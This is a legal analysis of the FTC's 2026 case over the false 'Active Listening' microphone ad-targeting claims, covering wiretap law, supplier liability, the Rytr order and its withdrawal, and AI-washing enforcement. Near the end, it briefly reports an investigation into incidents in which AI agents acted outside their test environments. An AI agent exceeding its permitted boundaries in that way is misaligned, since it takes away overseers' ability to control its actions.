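CMG's "totally legal" claim was also wrong as a general statement about recording. The federal Wiretap Act makes it a crime to intentionally intercept a conversation with a device when the speakers reasonably expect privacy. The law also covers anyone who uses the contents of a conversation knowing, or having reason to know, that it was illegally intercepted. CMG therefore could not have avoided liability just by leaving the recording to an app. Violators can be imprisoned for up to five years, and the people recorded can sue for damages.

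Recording is generally lawful under the federal act if one person in the conversation has consented. CMG would have had to argue that the phone's owner consented by accepting an app's terms. Courts look at what the terms disclosed. In a 2013 lawsuit over Gmail, a federal judge in California refused at an early stage to accept that users had agreed to let Google scan their email for advertising, because a reasonable reader of its policies might not have understood that it did so. A sentence about microphone access in an app's terms would have given CMG a weaker defense than Google had.

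About a dozen states generally require everyone in a private conversation to consent. Florida is one of them, so the air-conditioning company in Orlando would have needed everyone at the dinner table to agree. New Hampshire, where MindSift has its office, is another. An accurate answer to a worried customer would have been that the service was legal only if at least one person in every conversation had knowingly agreed, and in some states only if everyone had.

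### Voice search, guests and keywords

Suppose a recipe app asks for the microphone so that cooks can search by voice, then leaves it on through dinner. Pressing "allow" is a more deliberate choice than accepting a page of terms, but the FTC would probably still treat recording dinner as a different practice needing its own consent, because the request was about searching for recipes, just as InMarket's was about reward points. *Location Not Found*, guidance from the industry self-regulation body BBB National Programs, recommends that apps explain every purpose on a separate screen before the phone's own location request appears, advice that would also suit microphones.

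Consent is harder to judge if the app's stated reason for using the microphone is "for voice search and to personalise ads". That mentions advertising, but most people would assume it meant ads based on what they searched for. The developer would have to state that the app also uses everyday conversation, such as talk at dinner.

A host may have read and agreed to a clear explanation, but better wording cannot get consent from a guest who has not seen it. The kind of consent in the Kochava order would work less well for speech, because location data usually describes the person carrying the phone, while a microphone picks up everyone nearby. Under the federal Wiretap Act, the host's valid consent would cover a conversation between host and guest, but not one between two guests while the host is in another room. In Florida, the host's consent would not be enough for either conversation.

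A company might also try to avoid the issue by having the phone pick out keywords and discard the sound. The FTC's *Decision and Order* for CMG defines voice data as full or partial audio files of a person's voice or communications, and transcripts of those files. This closes most of the gap between recordings and text, and PPC Land considers it closed. But a phone that recognised the word "mortgage" and never saved any sound would arguably have produced no audio file to transcribe. The Center for AI and Digital Policy asked for a broader definition, and the FTC declined.

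That definition limits only what the companies may say about voice data under their orders, so a keyword service could still be unfair under Section 5. Discarding the audio would reduce the injury, because nobody could leak or replay the conversation, but a company would still learn that someone had been talking about a mortgage. The Wiretap Act would probably also apply, since it protects any information about the meaning of a conversation. The answer is much less clear if the phone does all the matching itself, picks an ad already stored on it and reports nothing, because it is hard to say that any company has obtained the conversation.

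## The suppliers' responsibility for the seller's false claims

The FTC charged MindSift and 1010 Digital Works with the same three false claims as CMG, because both firms had pitched Active Listening themselves. It also added a charge that CMG did not face. Count II of the *Complaint* against MindSift alleges that the firm gave CMG misleading language for its marketing materials, sales pitches and replies to customers. The FTC says MindSift thereby provided the "means and instrumentalities" of deception, which is itself a deceptive practice.

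Count II deals with customers who bought the service from CMG. An air-conditioning company in Orlando, for example, might never have heard of MindSift, because CMG sold the service under its own name. Under Count II, MindSift is responsible for what CMG told that customer because MindSift wrote it, even if MindSift told the customer nothing itself.

The FTC brings the same charge against the other supplier, 1010 Digital Works, but the background facts differ slightly. The FTC's *Complaint* against 1010 Digital Works alleges that the firm provided sales language to both CMG and MindSift, but not that MindSift wrote anything for it. Some of the copy may therefore have started with 1010 Digital Works and passed through MindSift, although Count II covers only what each firm gave CMG.

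### From wool labels to sales copy

The doctrine goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Federal Trade Commission v. Winsted Hosiery Company* (1922). The company sold retailers underwear in cartons labeled "Natural Merino", "Gray Wool" and "Australian Wool". None of the underwear was all wool, and some was only 10% wool. The company argued that the trade understood the labels and that it was not to blame if shoppers didn't. Justice Louis Brandeis rejected this argument because the labels still misled a substantial part of the public, and he wrote that a company that "furnishes another with the means of consummating a fraud" is a wrongdoer.

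Congress had not yet banned deceptive practices, so the Court treated the labels as unfair competition with honest manufacturers. Later courts applied the same reasoning to deception. By that reasoning, MindSift could be liable whether or not CMG believed the sales copy.

*The Regina Corporation v. Federal Trade Commission* (Kalodner, 1963), an appeals case, is closer to Count II because the supplier provided information for advertisements. Regina made vacuum cleaners and floor polishers, and gave retailers "suggested list prices" that few of them charged. Retailers printed these beside their own lower prices, which made an ordinary price look like a bargain. The court held Regina equally responsible for the advertisements it had helped pay for. Regina was also liable for the other advertisements because it had supplied the list prices.

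Kalodner wrote that the FTC did not have to prove intent to deceive. But Regina knew that its products usually sold for less, and the FTC's order covered only list prices that Regina knew or had reason to know were too high. The case therefore supports liability without intent more strongly than liability without knowledge.

When the FTC settled with Shell Oil, its commissioners disagreed about how far the doctrine reached. Shell sold an ingredient for fuel additives and gave its customers promotional materials and test results. Two customers then made deceptive claims to motorists about acceleration. *Public Statement of Chairman Pitofsky, Commissioner Anthony and Commissioner Thompson* (2000) concluded that Shell could be liable even though its customers were sophisticated companies that put the ingredient into their own products.

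In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle in Shell Oil Company, Inc*, Swindle (2000) agreed that the two customers had probably deceived motorists but did not think Shell had done so through its materials. According to the FTC, he also hoped the case would not extend liability to other ingredient suppliers and to testing laboratories. A laboratory that reports a result accurately has little control over how an advertiser describes it. MindSift is in a weaker position than Shell was because the FTC alleges that MindSift wrote the sales claims.

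### How this differs from aiding and abetting

If MindSift tells a business that Active Listening uses voice data, it makes its own false statement, which falls under Count I. If MindSift writes that claim for CMG to use, it supplies the means of deception. Aiding and abetting, by contrast, means knowingly helping another company's wrongdoing, even without supplying any of the false statements. A web designer who built CMG's pages knowing that the claims were false might fit that description.

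If supplying deceptive copy is a direct violation of Section 5, the FTC can argue that it need not prove the supplier's knowledge or intent. Aiding and abetting, by contrast, normally requires knowledge. In tort law, the helper must know that the other party is breaching a duty and must give substantial assistance. Criminal law also requires an intent to help bring about the crime.

The boundary between direct liability and aiding and abetting is not always clear. Before he became FTC chairman, Ferguson (2024) pointed out in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* that the agency has called means and instrumentalities a form of direct liability. But in 2008 it told Congress that the theory was an alternative to aiding and abetting for reaching "secondary actors". Courts also spoke of aiding and abetting in cases about punchboards, game boards that shops used to run illegal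 lotteries for merchandise.

A court might therefore ask whether a company makes a statement if it writes the words but another company delivers them. In *Janus*, a 2011 securities case, the Supreme Court held that the maker of a statement is whoever has ultimate authority over it, and compared other contributors to speechwriters. By that standard, only CMG made the claims. But the Court was interpreting the word "make" in a securities rule, whereas Section 5 bans deceptive practices more generally. Winsted Hosiery also remains good law, so MindSift would probably have lost an argument based on *Janus*.

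### The case against Rytr

In September 2024 the FTC tried to apply the doctrine to a general-purpose AI product. Rytr sold software that drafted 43 kinds of text, including emails, story plots and product reviews, which were listed under "Testimonial & Review". A user chose a tone, typed a few words and received up to three drafts. The FTC's *Complaint* against Rytr describes a session in which someone entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo". The software produced a review in the voice of a delighted dog owner whose pet smelled better, shed less and had a shinier coat.

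Because the user had supplied none of those details, the FTC alleged that such reviews would "almost certainly be false" if anyone posted them. It also cited Rytr's records, in which 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews. According to the FTC, one subscriber generated over 39,200 reviews of "replica" designer handbags and watches in December 2022. That is about 1,265 a day, too many for anyone to have based on personal experience.

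The FTC concluded that Rytr's review feature had little or no legitimate use. It charged the company with supplying the means of deception and with an unfair practice. Rytr settled, and that December the FTC issued an order banning it from offering any service for generating reviews.

The FTC did not allege that anyone had published a review generated with Rytr. Kelley Drye's *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position on Unfairness* called this unusual, because the agency usually pairs a means-and-instrumentalities charge with an allegation that someone committed the underlying deception.

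### What Ferguson's dissent required

Republican commissioners Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak voted against the case. Ferguson objected first that Rytr had not made a misleading statement to anyone. He wrote that the doctrine had traditionally covered products that are inherently deceptive or serve only to break the law, such as mislabeled clothing and lottery punchboards. It had also covered misleading marketing material that someone further down the supply chain repeats to consumers. The repeated statement must meet the ordinary test for deception.

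In Ferguson's view, Rytr's software fit neither description, because a real customer could use it to draft an honest review and correct any mistakes. The supplier of a product with both lawful and unlawful uses could be liable only if it knew or had reason to know that the recipient would use the product to violate Section 5. Ferguson relied on a 1963 case about Waltham Watch, which had licensed its famous name to a clock seller. Waltham was liable because it knew the seller was using the name to deceive people and did nothing to stop it.

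Ferguson argued that without a knowledge requirement, the FTC could pursue the makers of pencils, word processors and billboards. He compared Rytr with the Betamax video recorder, which the Supreme Court refused to treat as a copyright violation in 1984 because it had substantial lawful uses. He also thought it was too early for the FTC to regulate AI aggressively, and worried that banning a writing tool would restrict free speech.

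Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, added that Rytr's users chose the tone and decided whether a review was favorable and whether to post it. She saw little reason for Rytr to offer three drafts if it expected people to post them unread. She also warned that the FTC should not use settlements to advance theories that a court would probably reject.

The dissenters had a good point about the lack of a published review. Their explanation of the software's honest uses is plausible for someone reviewing one bottle of dog shampoo, but it doesn't account for the 39,200 reviews of replica goods. The FTC might have had a stronger case against Rytr if it had alleged that the company noticed customers generating reviews like these and continued to serve them.

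### The December 2025 reversal

On 22 December 2025 the FTC, whose only members were Chairman Ferguson and Commissioner Mark Meador, withdrew the order against Rytr. The *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* largely adopts Ferguson's reasoning but divides the case law into three situations instead of two. A supplier may be liable for giving sellers deceptive marketing material, for supplying an inherently deceptive product, or for supplying any product when it knows or has reason to know that the recipient will use it to break Section 5.

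The agency concluded that its own complaint described none of these. Rytr had written no marketing material for its customers, its software had legitimate uses, and nobody had alleged that it knew what users did with the reviews. The FTC acknowledged that some users had generated "hundreds or even thousands" of reviews, but did not mention the much larger totals in the original complaint. It also rejected the unfairness charge because it thought the complaint had failed to adequately allege likely injury and had ignored the tool's benefits.

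The immediate reason for the review was America's AI Action Plan of July 2025, in which the White House told the FTC to review its existing orders and, where appropriate, seek to change or withdraw any that "unduly burden AI innovation". Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes the withdrawal as the agency's first action to carry out that instruction.

The FTC's argument about innovation depended on its argument about the law. If Rytr had committed no violation, the order protected no one, so any burden it imposed was undue. The agency named no product that the order had kept off the market, and Rytr had stopped offering the review feature before the 2024 settlement. Rytr also agreed to the withdrawal, so nobody in the proceeding defended the original case. The decision is good evidence of what the current commissioners think the doctrine covers, but no court has tested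 it.

### The tool and the lie

Advertising Law Updates, a publication of the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, compares the two cases under the heading "Selling the tool vs. writing the lie". On this reading, the FTC probably won't pursue a company for selling a tool that others might misuse, but will pursue one that hands its reseller "the specific lies". The allegations support most of that distinction:

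| | Rytr | MindSift and 1010 Digital Works |
|---|---|---|
| What the company supplied | Software that drafted reviews from a user's prompts | Finished claims about a particular service |
| Alleged use on buyers | None | CMG used the claims to sell the service |
| Possible honest use | A first draft for a real customer to correct | None for the voice claim, because the service used no voice data |
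| Knowledge expressly alleged in the charge | None | None |

The firm's reading omits that the supplier of a neutral tool can be liable if it knows how a customer intends to misuse the tool, as in Waltham Watch. It also omits that Rytr's software itself wrote the false claim about the dog's shiny coat. A more useful distinction is who decided what to claim. MindSift allegedly chose false claims about its own service and gave them to CMG to repeat, whereas Rytr's users chose the product, the tone and whether to publish anything.

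Count II does not expressly allege knowledge, but this is consistent with Ferguson's dissent, in which he required knowledge for products with both lawful and unlawful uses and dealt with misleading marketing material separately. The FTC made the same distinction in the Rytr reversal, mentioning knowledge only for the supplier of an otherwise lawful product. Ferguson had set out his categories in September 2024, 20 months before the Active Listening settlements, so he did not devise them to justify Count II.

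The Shell case, which involved marketing material, is in some tension with Count II. Ferguson quoted the majority's rule that a company is liable for passing on a false claim "with knowledge or reason to expect" that consumers may be deceived. If that rule applies to all marketing material, the FTC would have to prove more than Count II states. It probably could have done so here, because it alleges that both suppliers resold email lists while writing answers to persuade doubtful customers that voice data was involved. A company doing that would have good reason to expect deception.

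### Edited templates, chatbots and misinformed suppliers

Resellers often edit the copy they receive. If MindSift had sent CMG a template with the line "our service uses voice data" and CMG had changed only the headline, MindSift would still have supplied the false claim. If MindSift had written "our service uses purchased email lists" and CMG had replaced that with a claim about microphones, CMG would have been the source of the false claim. MindSift would risk liability only if it knew or had reason to know what CMG was doing and kept supplying the service.

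Regina shows that a supplier can be liable for part of an advertisement that a retailer puts together. The Shell dispute is a better guide when the reseller turns a weak claim into a strong one. Suppose a supplier reports accurately that a list improved sales in one small test, and the reseller promises higher sales to everyone. Swindle's concern about testing laboratories is persuasive here because the supplier's statement was true. The supplier's position would be much worse if it had left out the test's limitations while encouraging resellers to advertise the result.

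A different problem would arise if CMG used a vendor's sales chatbot on its website and the chatbot told a customer, with no basis in the material it had been given, that Active Listening could hear through walls. CMG would be responsible for the claim because it had put the chatbot there to communicate with customers, and deception does not require intent. In 2024, a British Columbia tribunal held Air Canada responsible when its website chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The case is not authority under Section 5, but its reasoning seems sound here too.

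The vendor would have a reasonable defense under the Rytr reversal if the chatbot normally gave accurate answers. It would lose much of that defense if customers had reported that the chatbot described nonexistent features and the vendor knew that CMG was still using it to sell. Holyoak's argument about drafts would help the vendor less than it helped Rytr, because customers read a chatbot's answers before anyone can correct them. If the vendor had written the claim about hearing through walls into the chatbot's instructions, the case would look much more like Count II.

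Responsibility is hardest to decide when the supplier believes the false copy. MindSift might have argued that it did, since one of its founders described the firm as a distributor of someone else's technology, and 1010 Digital Works allegedly supplied it with sales language. Kalodner's opinion would still help the FTC because it does not require intent. MindSift could cite Ferguson's dissent, in which he wrote that Section 5 does not punish innocent conduct that "unwittingly facilitated" another company's violation. He was discussing products and services, but the principle could extend to a supplier that passed on copy in good faith.

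A supplier that checked the claim and received convincing but forged records would have a serious defense to Count II. A supplier that simply trusted its source would have a poor defense if the copy made an extraordinary claim or customers had begun to question it. Either supplier could still be liable under Count I for any false claims it made directly to buyers.

### Why CMG remained responsible

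CMG's statement that it relied on a vendor's sales materials is consistent with Count II, but it is not a defense to the charge against CMG, because the doctrine makes the supplier responsible in addition to the seller. Otherwise, two companies could divide the work and both escape liability, the seller by blaming the supplier that wrote the claims and the supplier by saying it never spoke to the customer.

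White-label selling gave CMG's customers even more reason to hold it responsible. They saw an established media company offering its own service and could not easily investigate a supplier whose name they might not know. If CMG could not get evidence from MindSift, it could at least have warned customers that it had not verified MindSift's claims.

The FTC's *Complaint* against CMG does not identify which passages on the company's website were written by MindSift or 1010 Digital Works. Even if these suppliers wrote all of them, CMG chose to publish the passages and profited from the sales.

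The final orders do not separately ban supplying deceptive copy to others. According to the FTC, MindSift's order prohibits it from making misrepresentations "directly or indirectly". That wording probably covers ghostwriting for a reseller of MindSift's own services. In a case about earnings claims, the FTC expressly barred Publishing.com from "assisting others" in making such claims unless the claims met conditions, including not being misleading. Similar wording would have clarified MindSift's duty when writing copy for another company's marketing service.

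CMG may have had a contractual right to recover some of its losses from MindSift, but that right would not have been a defense against the FTC. Companies that resell products under their own names often ask suppliers to guarantee that their claims are true and to cover the cost of legal action if they are not. CMG's agreement with MindSift is not public.

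## False claims about AI in FTC enforcement

AI washing means claiming that a product uses AI, or that AI gives it some ability, when it does not. The term is modeled on "greenwashing", which means exaggerating a product's environmental benefits. According to the law firm DLA Piper's alert *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026), the Active Listening action was the FTC's thirteenth AI-washing case since 2024. Seven of the latest eight concerned marketing to other businesses. The FTC has no special rule for such claims and judges them by its ordinary deception test.

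### Four kinds of AI washing

Some products promoted as using AI don't use any. In April 2025, for example, US prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with fraud. They alleged that he had told investors AI completed the app's purchases, when workers in the Philippines were completing them by hand.

Other products contain real AI that does a different job from the one advertised. Workado sold a detector that was supposed to identify whether a person or a program had written a text. The company said it had developed the detector using blog posts, Wikipedia entries and other varied material, but the FTC alleged that the underlying model could effectively classify only academic writing.

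A third kind of AI washing is exaggerating how well a product works. Workado advertised its detector as 98.3% accurate, but the FTC alleged that it was 53.2% accurate on non-academic text, slightly better than the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

The FTC's April 2025 announcement attributed the lower figure to independent testing, but the head of its consumer protection bureau attributed it to internal testing in *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium* (Mufarrige, 2026). If Workado ran the test itself, it probably knew that its advertising was wrong.

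The FTC can also challenge a performance claim because the seller never tested it. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had not tested whether the chatbot matched a human lawyer at drafting documents and giving advice, and had not hired lawyers to check the chatbot's work.

Finally, some sellers promise that AI will make the buyer money. Ecommerce Empire Builders charged almost $2,000 for training, or tens of thousands of dollars for a ready-made online shop, and told buyers they could make millions. The FTC alleged that buyers did not make the promised profits. It hardly matters whether the software used AI, because people were paying for the promised income.

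Air AI promised buyers profits and advertised "conversational AI" that could replace human customer service staff. The FTC alleged that buyers neither earned the promised profits nor made back what they had paid. The agency announced a proposed settlement with the company on 24 March 2026, according to Retail & Consumer Products Law's *FTC Updates* (2026).

### Active Listening without the word "AI"

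Active Listening comes closest to a product with no AI. The FTC alleges that CMG did not use "AI to detect pertinent conversations", which leaves open whether someone used AI elsewhere. For example, a data broker might have used machine learning to guess which homeowners would soon need an air conditioner. CMG could then have said truthfully that AI helped build the list, but that AI would have been doing a different job from the one CMG advertised.

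The FTC did not need to resolve this question, because none of the three claims charged in Count I is about AI. The denial that AI detected conversations appears among the supporting facts. The orders do not mention AI either, though their ban on misrepresenting the "qualities or features" of a service would cover a false claim about a service's AI.

The legal case would therefore have been almost the same if CMG had never used the word "AI". If CMG had told the air-conditioning company in Orlando that employees listened to the microphones and wrote down names, its statements about voice data, consent and location would still have been false.

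All three parts of Count I would have failed if CMG had found local names in real voice data, with the consent of the people recorded, but had used a simple keyword search instead of AI. The FTC could still have charged CMG with falsely claiming to use AI, and it could have relied on the presumption that express claims matter to buyers. But CMG would have had a much stronger defense, because a business that received the names of people who had just complained about their air conditioners might not care what software had found them.

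The FTC also avoided having to prove the absence of AI. That is hard because "AI" has no settled definition, and a company accused of having none can often point to software that sorts, scores or predicts. It is far easier to establish whether a company received any audio.

AI probably mattered more to the sale. CMG began offering the service in 2023, soon after ChatGPT had shown many people how well software could handle language. A business owner who wondered how anyone could sift through a whole city's conversations could accept "it's AI" as the answer. The term also affected how the public saw the case. The FTC described the service as falsely "AI-powered" in the first sentence of its May 2026 announcement, and lawyers have since treated the matter as an AI case.

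### Active Listening and five other cases

On 25 September 2024, the FTC announced Operation AI Comply and began grouping such cases under that name. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC Unveils Expanded Crackdown on AI Abuses* (2024), the agency said it was checking whether products "actually use AI as advertised" and work as promised. It was also looking for AI used in fraud and for automated tools with discriminatory effects, so the program covered more than AI washing.

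Nextgov's *FTC takes action against 5 AI companies under new initiative* (2024) lists the companies as DoNotPay, Rytr, Ascend Ecom, Ecommerce Empire Builders and FBA Machine. The last three sold ways of making money from online shops. The FTC's case against Rytr differed from the others because it concerned what customers might do with the company's writing software.

The table compares Active Listening with two of those cases and three later ones. Evolv sold security scanners to schools and other venues. AccessiBe sold a website add-on meant to help people with disabilities and promised it would meet the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), the usual technical standard.

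| Case | Claim | What the FTC alleged | Money | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay (2024) | A "robot lawyer" could replace a human one | The company had not tested it against human lawyers | $193,000 | No claim to perform like a lawyer without evidence |
| Ecommerce Empire Builders (2024) | An "AI-powered" online shop could earn millions | The profits did not materialize | Assets handed over for refunds | Ban on selling business opportunities |
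| Evolv (2024) | AI scanners would find weapons and ignore harmless items | The scanners missed some weapons and flagged harmless items | None | No unsupported claims about detection; some schools could cancel contracts |
| accessiBe (2025) | An AI add-on could make any website meet WCAG | It failed on basic parts of websites, such as menus and images | $1 million | No claim of WCAG compliance without evidence |
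| Workado (2025) | A detector was 98% accurate | It was 53% accurate on general text | None | No claims of accuracy without evidence |
| Active Listening (2026) | AI found local buyers from their conversations | The service was resold email lists, mostly not local | $930,000 from three companies | No misrepresentations about advertising services, voice data, consent or location |

Active Listening had a more basic defect than the other products. The FTC needed test results to show that Workado's detector failed, and in its case against DoNotPay it relied on the absence of tests. With Active Listening, it only had to find out what CMG had bought and resold. The most similar older case involved companies that sold one kind of pine under the name of another.

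This also helps explain why the restrictions differ. A better chatbot might one day match a lawyer at some tasks, so DoNotPay may make that claim once it can prove it. The FTC applied the same condition to claims that the service could replace any other professional. CMG's claims about voice data described what data the service used, which CMG could check in its own records.

The payments are a poor guide to how seriously the FTC regarded each case. The agency explained in its *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) that it can no longer use its main court power to recover money for ordinary Section 5 violations, because the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management* that the power doesn't extend to recovering money. As DLA Piper points out, the FTC would have had to win an order against CMG in its own administrative proceeding and then file a second case in federal court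 to get money for CMG's customers. What companies pay in these settlements therefore depends partly on bargaining. Sellers of business opportunities are more exposed because they often also break specific FTC rules, and courts can order refunds for those violations.

### From the 2023 guidance to the AI Action Plan

The FTC had warned companies about AI claims before Operation AI Comply. In February 2023, under President Biden, it published *Keep your AI claims in check* on its business blog. It told advertisers to ask whether they were exaggerating what a product could do, whether they could prove that it did something better than a product without AI, and whether it used AI at all. The FTC added that using an AI tool to develop a product does not mean the product itself contains AI.

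In March 2025, under President Trump, the FTC removed the Biden-era posts from its business blog, more than 300 in all. This removed useful advice but did not change the law, since the post had only explained how the FTC applied Section 5. A month later, the agency announced the Workado settlement on grounds similar to those in the post.

The AI Action Plan prompted the FTC to withdraw the Rytr order in December 2025. In *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence*, Krawiec treats the withdrawal as the clearest sign of a "new trajectory" for the agency. But in a March 2026 speech, the only withdrawn AI order Mufarrige mentioned was Rytr's, and he cited the Workado and Air AI cases as examples of good policy.

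Mufarrige argued that people will adopt a new technology more readily if they can trust what its sellers tell them. DLA Piper quotes similar testimony from Ferguson, who said in April 2026 that the agency was pursuing "bad actors who undermine innovation through deception". On this view, an administration that wants the AI industry to grow has a reason to punish AI washing.

Ferguson has been less willing to go further. Kelley Drye's *FTC Oversight Hearing* reports that in Senate testimony that month, the FTC said it would enforce existing law against fraud, misrepresentation and harm to children, but would not act as a general regulator of AI unless Congress gave it that role.

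### The proposed policy statement

In December 2025, President Trump ordered the FTC to explain how Section 5 applies when state laws require companies to alter the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The agency published a proposal on 1 July 2026 and took comments until 31 July. As of early December, it does not appear to have issued a final version.

The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) argues that a company may deceive its customers if it steers a system's answers in ways they would not reasonably expect, even if it is trying to obey a state law such as Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act. For example, if a company sells software that ranks job applicants and adjusts the rankings to comply with a state law on discrimination, an employer who expected unadjusted rankings may have been misled under the FTC's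 theory. The company might avoid the problem by truthfully telling customers what the system is designed to do.

The FTC also says that federal law overrides a state law of this kind where the two conflict. A court might well disagree, because a policy statement lacks the force of a statute or regulation.

Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) contrasts the proposal with earlier FTC work on AI, which dealt largely with claims about what products could do. CMG explicitly told customers that it used voice data, and the FTC could check whether it did. Under the proposal, however, the misleading claim could be an implied promise of objectivity, and people disagree about what counts as an objective answer on many subjects they ask AI about.

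Noble and Tsukayama (2026) criticize the FTC's AI policy proposal in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, arguing that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth" and that the agency should return to protecting consumers. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) compares the proposal to the FTC's 1978 attempt to limit television advertising of sugary foods to children, after which Congress cut back the agency's powers. Allowing steering if it is disclosed makes the proposal milder than a ban, but the FTC would still have to decide which answers counted as steered.

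### Retreat or a narrower target

Some lawyers think the FTC has retreated from policing AI, and the deleted guidance, the Rytr reversal and Ferguson's testimony all support that view. It best explains what has happened to cases based on something other than a seller's claims, such as the possible misuse of a general-purpose tool.

It does not explain why the FTC kept bringing AI-washing cases. Advertising Law Updates notes that many people took the Rytr reversal as a retreat, but cites the CMG case as evidence against that view. Ferguson's record also supports this reading, since he was a commissioner when the FTC approved the DoNotPay order 5–0 in January 2025.

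The CMG case is weaker evidence of new enthusiasm for such cases than it seems. Its file number begins with 24, and the FTC generally numbers its files by fiscal year, so staff probably opened the investigation between October 2023 and September 2024, under the previous chair, Lina Khan. Ferguson and Meador's decision to finish it shows that they thought the case worth bringing, but not that they would have opened the investigation themselves.

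The other reading, that the FTC has narrowed its work to plain falsehood, fits the Active Listening case very well and explains why the agency treated Rytr differently, since Rytr had told its customers nothing false. But it is slightly too narrow for the whole record, because the agency now concentrates on what sellers tell buyers, whether the claim is false or merely unsupported. DLA Piper notes that several recent cases rest on claims for which the company lacked enough evidence, and the FTC did not have to show that they were false. Workado's order, which the FTC made final under Ferguson, requires evidence for future claims about accuracy.

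The proposed policy statement does not fit either reading well. It is hardly a retreat, because it would extend the idea of deception to how companies shape a model's answers, even when those answers contain no plain falsehood.

Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that the FTC is investigating the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic and the AI safety evaluator METR. The investigation, which became public in September 2026, reportedly covers their handling of consumer data, their safety controls and incidents in which AI agents acted outside their test environments. Ferguson has insisted that existing law already makes companies responsible for what their agents do. The FTC could still charge a company with deception if the company had misdescribed its safeguards, but a charge based only on the agents' conduct would go well beyond AI washing.

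## What the orders require and who gets the money

The FTC issued separate but nearly identical orders against the three companies on 26 August 2026. Each company must pay a fixed sum, refrain from certain kinds of false claims and let the agency check on it for 20 years, but may continue to sell advertising.

### The four banned kinds of claim

The FTC's order bars MindSift from misrepresenting, expressly or by implication, the "qualities or features" of its advertising or marketing services, how it gathers and uses voice data, whether people have agreed to this, and how well the services can target a geographic area. The ban also binds the company's officers, employees, agents and lawyers, and anyone working with them, once they have actual notice of the order.

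Three of the subjects match the claims in Count I. The ban on misrepresenting "qualities or features" is much broader. If CMG lied about how many people had heard a radio advertisement, it would violate its order even though the lie had nothing to do with microphones.

The broader ban also covers a false claim that phones pick out keywords without saving any sound. Such keywords might not meet the orders' definition of voice data, but the claim would still misrepresent a feature of the service.

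CMG's order differs from the two suppliers' orders in one clause, which makes it narrower. The suppliers' orders apply to "advertising or marketing services" without specifying who offers them, while CMG's covers only services "offered by Respondent, or any business Respondent controls". The clause does make clear that CMG can't avoid the ban by selling through a subsidiary, and PPC Land reads it as widening the order for that reason.

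If an unrelated firm bought time on a CMG radio station to advertise its own marketing service and falsely said the service used voice data, CMG's order would not apply. Neither CMG nor a business it controls offers that service. If MindSift wrote the same commercial, MindSift's order probably would apply. CMG had an obvious reason to want this limit on its order, since it broadcasts other companies' commercials, but the FTC has not explained the limit. CMG's order would cover Active Listening, because CMG offered it under its own name.

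MindSift's order also expressly covers the company's "successors and assigns", words that do not appear in CMG's. If CMG sold its marketing arm, the buyer could therefore argue that the order did not bind it, although CMG would have to tell the FTC within 14 days if the sale might affect compliance.

### Twenty years of records and checks

Each company had to send the FTC a sworn acknowledgment of its order within 10 days of the order taking effect. It must also give copies to its directors, officers and relevant managers, and collect a signed receipt from each. New managers must get a copy before they start, and this requirement will still apply to CMG's marketing arm in 2040.

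The orders schedule only one full compliance report from each company, due a year after the orders were issued. Each company must describe under oath all its businesses, how it advertises them and what it has changed to comply. The FTC can demand further sworn reports at any time, and the company then has 10 days to respond.

For 20 years, the companies must also keep accounts, staff records, customer complaints, refund requests and a copy of each different advertisement that makes a claim covered by the order. Most of these records must be kept for five years each. For every covered claim, the companies must keep the material they relied on and any evidence that casts doubt on the claim until five years after they last make it.

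For example, CMG might sell a list of people within ten miles of Orlando and then find in an internal analysis that only 12% of them live there. It would have to keep the analysis and give it to the FTC on request. It must also keep any record that tends to show it has broken the order, so destroying one would be another violation.

Under these terms, the companies must keep whatever evidence they have, but they do not have to test a claim before making it, as Workado must for its accuracy claims. PPC Land therefore goes slightly too far in describing the terms as a duty to substantiate claims about voice data, consent and location. Still, a company with no evidence on file would have difficulty defending a factual claim if the FTC questioned it.

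FTC staff may also pose as customers or suppliers without warning. This is useful because CMG allegedly kept making its claims in private presentations for months after taking down the web pages. An investigator could call as the owner of an air-conditioning company and ask whether CMG can find people who have been complaining about the heat.

The orders expire on 26 August 2046 unless the government sues in federal court over a violation. A lawsuit filed in August 2040, for instance, would extend the order against the company being sued to August 2060. If the company won, the original date would stand.

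### Refunds and penalties

The companies' lawyers already held the money in escrow when the FTC issued the orders. The orders took effect on publication, and the companies then had eight days to pay. If the FTC published them on 27 August, the day it announced them, the deadline was 4 September. Each day of delay would count as a separate violation, so a supplier that paid its $25,000 one day late could in theory owe a penalty of more than $50,000.

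The FTC plans to use these payments for redress, meaning refunds to misled buyers. A fine or civil penalty, by contrast, punishes a company and normally goes to the government. Some news headlines called the payments fines, including Bloomberg Law's *FTC Fines Cox Media Group Over Deceptive Ad Targeting Claims* (2026) and IBTimes UK's *FTC Fines Cox Media Group $880,000 Over Fake Phone Microphone Active Listening*. A law blog, the Retail & Consumer Products Law Observer (2026), called the $930,000 "penalties".

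The FTC generally cannot obtain a civil penalty for a first violation of Section 5, but it can obtain up to $53,088 per violation if a company later breaks an order. CMG, MindSift and 1010 Digital Works now risk those penalties if they violate their orders.

Suppose CMG sells a new service to 40 businesses in 2027 and falsely tells each of them that it uses voice data. Each business pays $100 a day for 30 days, or $3,000, so CMG takes in $120,000. If a court counted each sale as one violation, the maximum penalty would be

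40 × $53,088 = $2,123,520,

or almost 18 times what the customers had paid. A court could also count the violations differently, for example by advertisement or by day, and a judge would probably set the penalty well below the maximum. Before the order, CMG could not have faced this penalty for the same 40 sales.

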